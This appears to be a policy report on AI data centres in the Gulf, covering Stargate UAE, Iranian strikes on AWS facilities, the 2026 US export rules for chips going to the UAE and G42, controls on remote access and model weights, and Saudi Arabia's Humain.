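OpenAI has not said publicly whether it would train models in Abu Dhabi. Its announcement called Stargate a platform for "frontier-scale compute capacity", which could include training, but the benefits it listed all come from running finished models. Emirati ministries, hospitals and schools would get OpenAI's tools, the whole country would get ChatGPT, and the cluster could provide compute to users within 2,000 miles. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, likewise described Stargate as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models. Distance from users matters for answering their requests but not for training, so serving users seems to be the main purpose.

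No publicly known rule or agreement requires OpenAI to use the cluster only for serving models. Now that the Diffusion Rule's limit on compute abroad is gone, OpenAI could switch some or all of it to training without telling anyone.

OpenAI has said little about how it would protect model weights at the site. It wrote that the project would help allies get access to AI "responsibly and securely", but it did not describe any safeguards. A cluster that only serves users needs safeguards as much as one that trains models, because both hold copies of the weights. Cisco's security system should help against intruders who come in over the network, but it would do less against someone with physical access to the servers. In 2024 Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" to guard against physical access, and OpenAI has not announced anything comparable.

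OpenAI also did not say what share of the capacity it would reserve for Emirati use. It presented Stargate UAE as the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". In practice, the UAE would be renting access to models, while an American company would hold the weights and could withdraw that access. Reuters reported that officials have considered putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains, which may be a sign that the Emirati state expects to use part of the wider campus itself.

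### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Early the next day Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They damaged two in the UAE and one in Bahrain and disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. This was possibly the first wartime attack on data centres. The American military, which ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

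Cloud companies protect customers against breakdowns by duplicating power, water and network links and storing copies of data at several sites. AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, says AWS designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. Spreading data between nearby sites works best when the sites fail independently, but Iran hit two in the same country at once.

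More than six months later, a damaged AWS facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Journal. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for finishing repairs. Some customers lost data permanently, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

Iran attacked again in July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites there, which is less than the Guards claimed but still serious.

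Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but there is no report of a strike on it. In April Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video that showed a map of its location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public until then. Two people told Reuters that the map was right and that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The base may give the campus better air defences than most places in the country, but it is also one of Iran's main targets.

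Damage to cables could cut off a data centre even if no missile hits it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz and new threats from Yemen's Houthis in the Red Sea had put both of the region's main internet routes in conflict zones. A cluster that serves users across three continents depends heavily on those routes, much more than one that trains a model, because most training traffic stays inside the building.

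Outsiders have only a rough idea of the damage. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian strikes. Emirati companies' statements that all is going to plan therefore also deserve some caution.

### How the plans changed

In September 2026 six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, but four of the six said the rest of the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground buildings, and the new designs included interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost.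 G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously. Both accounts could be true, because the two buildings went up on time.

Splitting the campus across several sites would affect training more than serving, because a training run works best on chips at one site. Five 1-gigawatt sites could serve users as well as a single campus, but they would be harder to combine for one very large run. Each site would still be large enough to train a frontier model by today's standards, so splitting the campus would not prevent frontier training in the UAE.

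Some advisers would go further and move the work itself. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, suggested to Semafor that contracts should allow critical AI systems to shift to secure sites in allied countries within minutes. OpenAI could do this with its models, since it can keep copies of the weights anywhere, but it would need spare chips elsewhere to run them, and few companies leave hundreds of thousands of chips idle. G42 has some chips elsewhere, because it is building data centres in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States.

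A strike on Stargate UAE would probably harm OpenAI less than Abu Dhabi. A developer can resume an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint on other machines, but the owner of the cluster loses the hardware. If G42 owns the chips, Emirati investors have about $7.6 billion at risk in two buildings, and OpenAI would mainly lose computing capacity it had planned to use.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Mohammed Soliman called it "misguided" to conclude that the strikes had ended the Gulf's ambitions in AI. He was right about Emirati investment. Khazna kept building and told Bloomberg that customer demand had not slowed. Foreign companies have been more hesitant. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned in the same Bloomberg article that without long commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech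 property without servers. The unsigned lease is the best evidence for that view, though it isn't clear how much the war contributed to it.

### The case for building in Abu Dhabi

Supporters of the project have included the Trump administration, OpenAI and at least one former Biden administration official. Their arguments are about energy, money, customers and China.

Industrial electricity costs five or six cents a kilowatt-hour in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, about half the American price, according to the energy publication Latitude Media. A gigawatt used for a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of five and a half cents would save about $480 million. That is around 6% of the annual cost of the cluster itself, which is about $7.6 billion if Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost is spread over five years. Extra spending on concrete, air defences and insurance could easily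 cancel out the saving.

How soon a company can get a gigawatt matters more, and the Emirati government has an advantage here because it controls the land and the utilities. But the supply has limits. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The war also raised gas prices for UAE consumers by 30% in April, The Next Web reported.

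Latitude Media notes that Gulf sovereign funds can invest faster and on a larger scale than private markets. That is a reason to take their money, but not to build in their countries. The UAE already invests in American data centres and promised in May 2025 to pay for more. Its money would justify building in the Gulf only if Abu Dhabi would refuse to invest in America without a campus of its own. Perhaps it would, since it asked to host the campus.

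The Commerce Department emphasised the short delay for users near the UAE. Light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometres through optical fibre, or 32 milliseconds for the round trip. A round trip from the American east coast would take at least 110 milliseconds. A user in Cairo or Mumbai would save about a tenth of a second, which is noticeable in a spoken conversation but doesn't matter when an agent works for an hour.

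The argument about China is the most important of the four for Washington. According to Semafor, Amos Hochstein, an energy envoy under Biden, said in October 2025 that the United States had "never been able to restrict technology" and should court countries that might otherwise fall into China's sphere of influence. He added that he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, because Spain had put Huawei equipment into its intelligence systems. Chris Lehane of OpenAI made a similar case for building AI on "democratic rails" in Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

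Hochstein's argument assumes that China could have supplied the Gulf instead. Chinese chipmakers have struggled to meet demand at home, so they probably could not have supplied a gigawatt of comparable chips in 2025. G42 had also already given up Huawei hardware in exchange for Microsoft's investment and much smaller shipments of chips. The argument still has some force, because China may be able to offer more as its production grows, and a country full of Nvidia servers and American software would find it expensive to switch. But this is a reason to sell the UAE enough to keep it as a customer, and doesn't explain why the right amount is 5 gigawatts.

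### The case against building there

Opponents can cite the fear of losing control of chips abroad, which motivated the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, and the doubts about G42 that Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar had raised in Congress. After the strikes, Latitude Media objected more broadly that the Trump administration had placed infrastructure it called vital to national security in a region that American forces have to defend, and that this infrastructure relies on foreign fuel and on money from funds with their own agendas.

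Washington still has some leverage because it can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but that threat works slowly and would not stop a host country from misusing the chips it already has.

The project could also give Abu Dhabi leverage over OpenAI. If a large part of the company's capacity were there, the emirate could threaten its power supply or delay a permit to win a concession. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping the UAE's share of its compute small. For the same reason, American officials might have preferred to cap the share of its compute that each company could place in the UAE.

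Critics also worry about theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them has the model permanently and a later export ban would not get it back. Skilled spies could attempt this in Texas too, but in Abu Dhabi the national security adviser chairs the company that built the data centre. If the state wanted the weights, it could choose the guards and engineers and would have little to fear from the police. Newer Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted in memory while it runs, which makes copying harder, though people with physical control of a machine have the best chance of defeating such protections.

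The UAE would also have strong reasons not to steal OpenAI's models. If it were caught, it would lose its supply of chips, and it can already pay to use the same models. It would be most tempted if relations with Washington broke down, since it would then have less to lose. OpenAI could prepare for that by employing the people who handle the machines and keeping its strongest models out of the country. It has not said whether it would do either.

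Dependence on an autocratic government is harder to address with technical safeguards. OpenAI's employees in Abu Dhabi would be subject to Emirati law, including its limits on speech. Officials could demand a user's conversations or ask for changes in what ChatGPT tells people about the ruling family. Supporters reply that American companies have worked in the Gulf for decades and that Emiratis are better off with an American chatbot than a Chinese one. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains what OpenAI would do if it received such an order. The company would face that question even without a data centre, because it has agreed to provide ChatGPT across the UAE and has signed contracts with the government. A long lease on a gigawatt of data-centre capacity would make refusing more expensive.

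## The American export rules of July and November 2026

American export law will largely determine how G42 fills its two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, and BIS changed that law twice in 2026. On 10 July it allowed the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. On 19 November it restricted the compute that data centres anywhere in the world, including Abu Dhabi, may provide to Chinese companies.

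### How the July rule works

The UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023 because it was in country group D:4. In July BIS moved it from that group to A:5, the group of close partners. That alone would have exempted almost every company in the country from the licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE in it. An ordinary company in Dubai therefore still needs a licence to receive an H100.

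The licence exemption is for approved entities, which BIS lists in a new supplement to the regulations. A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The purchaser and any middleman need not be listed, so an investor could pay for chips that G42 receives and uses. The rule doesn't limit quantity, whereas G42's November 2025 licence covered 35,000 chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
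|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Applies to chips and servers for the UAE |
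| Other companies | No | No | May apply for approval |

Strategic Trade Authorization is a licence exception that lets close partners receive military equipment, some satellites and other sensitive goods, subject to conditions and record-keeping. BIS noted that the exception would let the American companies import thermal cameras to guard their data centres. G42 does not qualify for it and may need a licence for such cameras, although it can import a hundred thousand chips without one.

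BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the rule would eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The number is small, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each application gave officials a chance to ask questions and attach conditions.

### Who is on the list and who is not

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, and BIS gave no reason. The omission probably matters little for now, because Anthropic can apply for approval and could presumably rent capacity in the UAE from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But its rivals OpenAI and xAI can already put their own chips there without a licence.

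The approval of government agencies may prove more important. As the rule is written, the Emirati armed forces could buy enough chips to train a frontier model without BIS reviewing the purchase. They would still need staff or a contractor to train it. Their approval would not cover a contractor, which would need its own if it received the chips itself.

The status of Abu Dhabi's own model developers is less clear. MBZUAI is a state-funded university and could count as a grantee, which would exclude it. TII belongs to a government council, so it has a better claim to be an agency, but BIS has not named either institution. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but G42's entry covers only the parent and G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has a separate entry. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has none, so G42 may have to be the formal recipient of chips that go into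 Khazna's buildings.

MBZUAI may not need approval if G42 owns the chips. BIS has long held that using a computer over a network is different from receiving it. On that view, a university that rents time on G42's cluster is a customer, not an end user of the exported chips. G42 could then rent MBZUAI enough compute for a much larger successor to K2 Horizon without either applying for approval. This is probably the most direct way the July rule could help an Emirati institution build a frontier model.

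MGX, the investment company founded by Mubadala and G42, received a promise instead of an approval. The promise takes up one sentence of a 17-page rule, as CNBC pointed out in a story republished by ChinaTechNews as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about it. The payment does not show why officials wrote the sentence, but BIS did not explain why it singled out MGX, which makes it hard to dispel the suspicion that the two are connected.

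### G42's deadline for becoming American

G42 and Core42 have approval for only nine months. BIS wrote that they would have to apply for authorisation again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* also reports a 270-day period. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April, but the rule uses 6 April throughout.

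The binding part of the rule provides only that the approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no mention of nationality. On a literal reading, BIS could let the approval lapse even if G42 became American, or extend it even if G42 remained Emirati. The deadline therefore leaves most of the power with whoever is running the Commerce Department next April.

BIS also did not define a "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster interprets the phrase as a company headquartered in the United States. G42 might meet that definition by creating an American holding company and moving some executives there, without Sheikh Tahnoon selling any shares. But export rules often also depend on where the ultimate parent is, and G42's parent, Royal Group, is in Abu Dhabi. G42 could pass a test based on the parent only if the sheikh gave up control.

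G42 seems to be preparing for something closer to the stricter test. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September the talks were about an American majority stake. G42 does not appear to have announced a sale by early December, which left it four months to find buyers, agree on a price and persuade BIS that the sale was enough.

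A majority stake would be significant if the buyers were independent of Abu Dhabi and could choose the board. It would matter much less if Sheikh Tahnoon kept special voting rights, or if the buyers were American funds that had raised much of their money from the Gulf. BIS would need to examine the shareholders' agreement as well as the size of the stake.

American ownership would give Washington more power over G42, because American courts and regulators could act directly against the parent company and its managers. The UAE would keep its powers as the host state. American ownership also would not settle who can use the chips to train models, since an American G42 could keep renting them to MBZUAI.

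If G42 missed the deadline, it would need licences for new chips, but the rule does not require it to give up those already delivered. It therefore has a strong reason to import as many as it can before April. The two buildings at Stargate UAE could hold about 100,000 GB300s, which would remain useful for several years even if BIS never approved another shipment.

### What the July rule asks of recipients

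A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences, has no stated role, although some of its officials had doubted that G42 had broken with China.

BIS described the test for companies seeking Strategic Trade Authorization as a case-by-case assessment of American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". Companies seeking licence-free chips use the same procedure, but BIS set out no separate test for them. It also did not explain how G42 had met any test, despite the company's past dealings with Huawei.

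BIS defended the rule mostly on the ground that the UAE is an ally. It cited the two countries' work against Iran, including the UAE's part in the war that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld 2026), a Reuters report, also described the change as a source of revenue for American technology companies. On the danger of diversion, BIS relied on the UAE's trade controls and on the American officer BIS keeps there. These are reasonable grounds for trusting the Emirati government with military equipment, but weaker grounds for trusting one company, chaired by the president's brother, with an uncapped supply of chips.

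Approved entities do not have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report large training runs, or follow any policy on publishing or withholding weights. The rule also sets no security standard for the data centres. Individual licences can include such terms, and Microsoft's included security terms, but G42 no longer needs a licence.

BIS has set more specific rules for other buyers. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for some chips going to China, up to roughly the level of the H200, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy sets conditions on customer screening and independent testing of the chips. A stricter overall policy makes sense for China, which concerns Washington much more than the UAE does. But customer screening is just as relevant in Abu Dhabi, where the main fear is that Chinese companies will use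 the chips. The July rule left screening to G42's own policies and its private agreement with Microsoft.

BIS could have required G42 to have an outside specialist test its models, or to tell the American government before starting a very large training run. One could argue that AI safety requirements do not belong in an export rule, because BIS officials know about goods, shipments and front companies, and few of them could judge whether a developer had tested a model properly. A condition that BIS could not assess might become a formality, though an outside specialist could have done the testing. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed in 2025 that Washington make continued access to chips conditional on commitments from the Gulf states. G42 wanted licence-free chips badly enough to consider selling control of itself, so it would probably have accepted some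 testing requirements too.

After the rule came out, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, concluded that it was unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls so much. The administration could point to Emirati investment, help against Iran and a possible change in G42's ownership. But it already had most of the investment and help, and it granted the approval before G42 had changed its ownership.

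### The November rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American law usually let a Chinese company rent thousands of H100s in another country, even though it could not buy one. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. In 2009, few people expected rented computers to matter for national security.

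The new rule regulates chips according to what their owner will do with them, which export lawyers call an end-use control, and does not declare renting to be an export. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000 and will review applications case by case.

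*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the text of the rule, applies the control to data centres "wherever located". Johnson (2026), however, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries. The rule's text uses the terms "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

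The threshold is easier to understand in chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The threshold equals 95 servers of eight H100s each, which together draw about a megawatt. A few hundred of the newer, faster GB300s would reach the same total. The threshold is about 0.3% of the roughly 253,000 H100-equivalents that the first phase of Stargate UAE would hold.

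At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would sustain about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A Chinese developer could use them to train a model like K2 Horizon's flagship (2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) in about three months. A year-long training run would use just under 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier-scale training run on rented chips at one site, but it still allows developers to train smaller models, run experiments and adapt models that others have trained.

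BIS anticipated some ways of avoiding the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips, the control still applies, and its owner or operator needs the licence. An operator also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

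Other gaps remain. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine them for one training run, but it could run a different experiment on each operator's chips. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a combined limit on compute for Chinese companies. If the limit applies to each customer separately, one operator could serve many Chinese companies at just under 760 H100s apiece. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up capacity, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

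BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models. An operator would have to know what its customer was running, and a large social media company has many engineers who could do both kinds of work on the same machines.

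### Whether the November rule binds G42

G42's July approval does not exempt it from the November rule. BIS wrote in July that approval would not override the licence requirements in part 744 of its regulations, which contains its end-use and end-user controls. The November control is in that part, at section 744.24, and has no exception for approved entities in the UAE. G42 would therefore need a licence to use its chips to provide a Chinese company with more compute than the threshold allows, even though it needed none to import them.

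American companies in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, can likewise bring in chips freely but cannot rent a large share of them to a Chinese customer without permission. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, so an approved recipient cannot simply pass its chips to a listed company such as Huawei.

This gives G42 its first clear public duty to limit Chinese customers' access to all the advanced American chips it holds, which goes further than its agreement with Microsoft or its own screening policy. The new control depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so it covers Chinese firms that Washington has never listed.

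The rule does not restrict G42's own work. G42, MBZUAI or an Emirati ministry could train a model of any size on G42's chips, because none of them has a Chinese parent. So could companies from India, Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it would probably also cover a model that G42 trained on commission from one. It would be harder to apply if G42 trained the model for itself and later sold a copy to a Chinese company.

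BIS has threatened consequences for governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE could lose what it gained in July if its status were lowered. A threat against the whole country might influence Abu Dhabi more than a fine on G42, but carrying it out against an ally that hosts American troops would also harm American interests.

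### What happened to the control on model weights

The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, which BIS had created in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the removal changed little in practice. But it means a later administration can no longer start enforcing that classification.

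The Diffusion Rule would never have controlled the weights of K2 Horizon, because the institute published them and the training run was far below the rule's threshold. The special control no longer applies to American companies' closed models, so OpenAI can now copy its strongest model to Abu Dhabi without a licence designed for that purpose, although general American sanctions and restrictions on particular recipients may still apply. The largest change concerns any closed frontier model that an Emirati company trains in Abu Dhabi in the future. Without the Diffusion Rule, its weights would probably be a foreign product outside BIS's reach, and the company could sell them to a buyer in Beijing.

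American law now requires a supplier to obtain a licence before renting 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company. An Emirati company that trained a model on 100,000 H100s for its own purposes and then sold the weights to the same Chinese company might not need one, even though the weights would be more valuable than the rented computing power.

There are good arguments against controlling weights. A file is much easier to move secretly than a rack of servers, so enforcement would be difficult. A control could also discourage foreign developers from using American chips. The Diffusion Rule's version exempted open models, which anyone in China can download. The case for a control depends on how likely an Emirati laboratory is to train a model more capable than the open ones. Judging by K2 Horizon, this seems some way off, but G42 could soon have enough chips to close most of the gap in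 compute.

BIS still has indirect leverage. It could refuse to renew G42's approval or put a company that sold weights to China on the Entity List, but either step would punish the seller only after the sale.

### How much BIS can see

BIS pointed to its export control officer in the UAE when it defended the July rule. These officers visit companies that have received American goods to check that the goods are where they should be. In a large data centre, an inspector can compare serial numbers with shipping records and look for empty racks, and a company would struggle to hide the loss of several thousand chips. Inspections depend on the company and the Emirati government cooperating, though G42 has good reason to do so while its approval is temporary.

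Checking remote access is much harder, because the chips never leave the data centre. An inspector would need each customer's contracts and ownership records, and some evidence of how many chips each one used. The November rule gives this work to data-centre operators and chip exporters, who must investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. An operator is liable if it "knows" about a prohibited use, which in export law includes ignoring strong signs of one. A Chinese buyer could still work through a company in a third country whose owners were hard to trace.

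BIS is probably too small to check much of this itself. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, called the agency understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped when it criticised the Gulf chip deals of 2025. The Capitol Forum reported that BIS's own head was still complaining of understaffing when the July rule came out. The rule reduces the number of licences BIS staff must process, but they also learn less about each shipment before it leaves.

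The public evidence that chips have passed through the UAE to China is thin. In February 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business also operate in the UAE, according to the article, which does not connect G42 to the smuggling. The more serious allegation about G42 and Chinese missiles also comes from unnamed people.

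The largest recent case to become public involves Megaspeed, which Johnson describes as a Chinese company. Johnson cites reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. The diversion is unproven, and the case has no reported connection to G42 or the UAE, but it shows that a buyer can acquire chips worth billions of dollars before American officials are sure where they have gone.

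In November BIS imposed a new licence requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The list includes two of the three countries in the Reuters report but not the third, the UAE, though unapproved companies there also need a licence. American companies can receive chips in the five listed countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS. The July rule does not set out a similar reporting duty for chips going to G42.

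If G42 became American, it could probably also use the exemption for American companies in those five countries, which would help it expand abroad as well as at home.

Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected criticism of the July rule, calling some of the commentary inaccurate and arguing that the UAE's new status would improve security. His argument has some merit, because the approved list concentrates licence-free chips in a few large organisations that have a lot to lose and are easier to watch than dozens of small traders. Smugglers have generally preferred obscure intermediaries to prominent companies. But licences could also have limited imports to a few companies, and they would have kept BIS's power to attach conditions.

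BIS may also not be fully committed to the stricter of the two rules. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may only have been crediting the right departments, or its leaders may have been distancing themselves from a rule they did not want. BIS will still have to enforce it, including against the Emirati companies it exempted from licences in July.

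## Humain and Saudi Arabia's data centres

In July 2026, BIS let approved entities in the UAE import advanced chips without licences, but it made no such change for Saudi Arabia, so Humain, the kingdom's national AI company, still needs American permission for its chips. Humain plans to have more than 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034, which would exceed the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

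### Owners and money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power, develop models and sell AI products. In November 2026 the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, and the PIF kept 51%. Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so the deal did not bring in an independent owner.

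Humain also wants money from outside the state. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced on LinkedIn in September that he was hiring a team to prepare a stock-market listing (Martin, 2026, *HUMAIN prepares to go public*). He had earlier said he aimed to list in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Humain was also trying to raise $2.5 billion for data centres from Saudi and foreign investors. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, the Saudi infrastructure fund (Arab News, 2026, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*).

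These sums are small compared with Humain's plans. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, including chips. At that cost per gigawatt, Aramco's cash, the $2.5 billion and the Infra financing would together pay for about 150 megawatts. Customers, chipmakers and banks could pay for much of the rest, but banks usually want signed customers before they lend.

An adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF wants its companies to draw less on the state, and that a listing in 2029 would come before most of Humain's spending. A New York listing would help outsiders by requiring Humain to publish audited accounts and describe its main business risks, though it would not require the company to publish safety tests of its models.

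Amin also plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which Humain would use to find customers for its data centres. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom.

### Announced and built capacity

In September 2026 Humain was planning 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. In November its owners put the 2030 figure at 3 gigawatts without explaining the increase. Aramco's computing assets cannot account for most of the increase, because all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of only 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021.

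| Project | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | First chips running by September 2026; up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 |
| Aramco's data centre with chips from the American company Groq | 19,000 chips | Built before Aramco bought into Humain |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | Installation due to start in late 2026 and continue in 2027 |
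| Data centre for xAI | About 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon's AI zone with Humain | Up to 50 megawatts | Due by 2028 |

The best evidence of working hardware is for the joint venture. Its AMD MI355X chips are serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Aramco planned to move the Groq centre, among other assets, to Humain, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Groq designed its chips to run finished models quickly, so that centre would be of little use for training.

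Amazon and Microsoft are also opening ordinary cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that serve one area. Amazon's will cost $5.3 billion and was due in December 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Microsoft expected to open its own to customers in November, according to the Bloomberg article in Al-Eqtisadiah. The American companies run these regions themselves, so Humain does not control the computing capacity they add in the kingdom.

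Humain says the war with Iran has not delayed its plans. An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but that international ones were divided, with some preferring to wait. Amazon lost facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. It could move Gulf customers to a nearby Saudi cloud region, though that is also within range of Iranian missiles.

### The American licence of November 2025

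On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to Humain, and the same number to G42. The chips were worth roughly $1 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

The 35,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 87,500 H100s and would draw about 68 megawatts, including their servers. A training run using all of them at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. The licence therefore covers enough chips for the final training run of a frontier model, if Humain put them in one place and used them for nothing else.

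Humain and G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not publish the requirements. It wrote that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, so officials may still have been working out details when they announced the approvals.

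The licence covers about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain has said it will buy. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised Humain 18,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, according to JPT's *Aramco Signs MOUs Worth Up to $90 Billion*. By November Humain was talking about 600,000, according to the news aggregator Particle in *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. That many GB300s would need about 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice the power of the xAI site.

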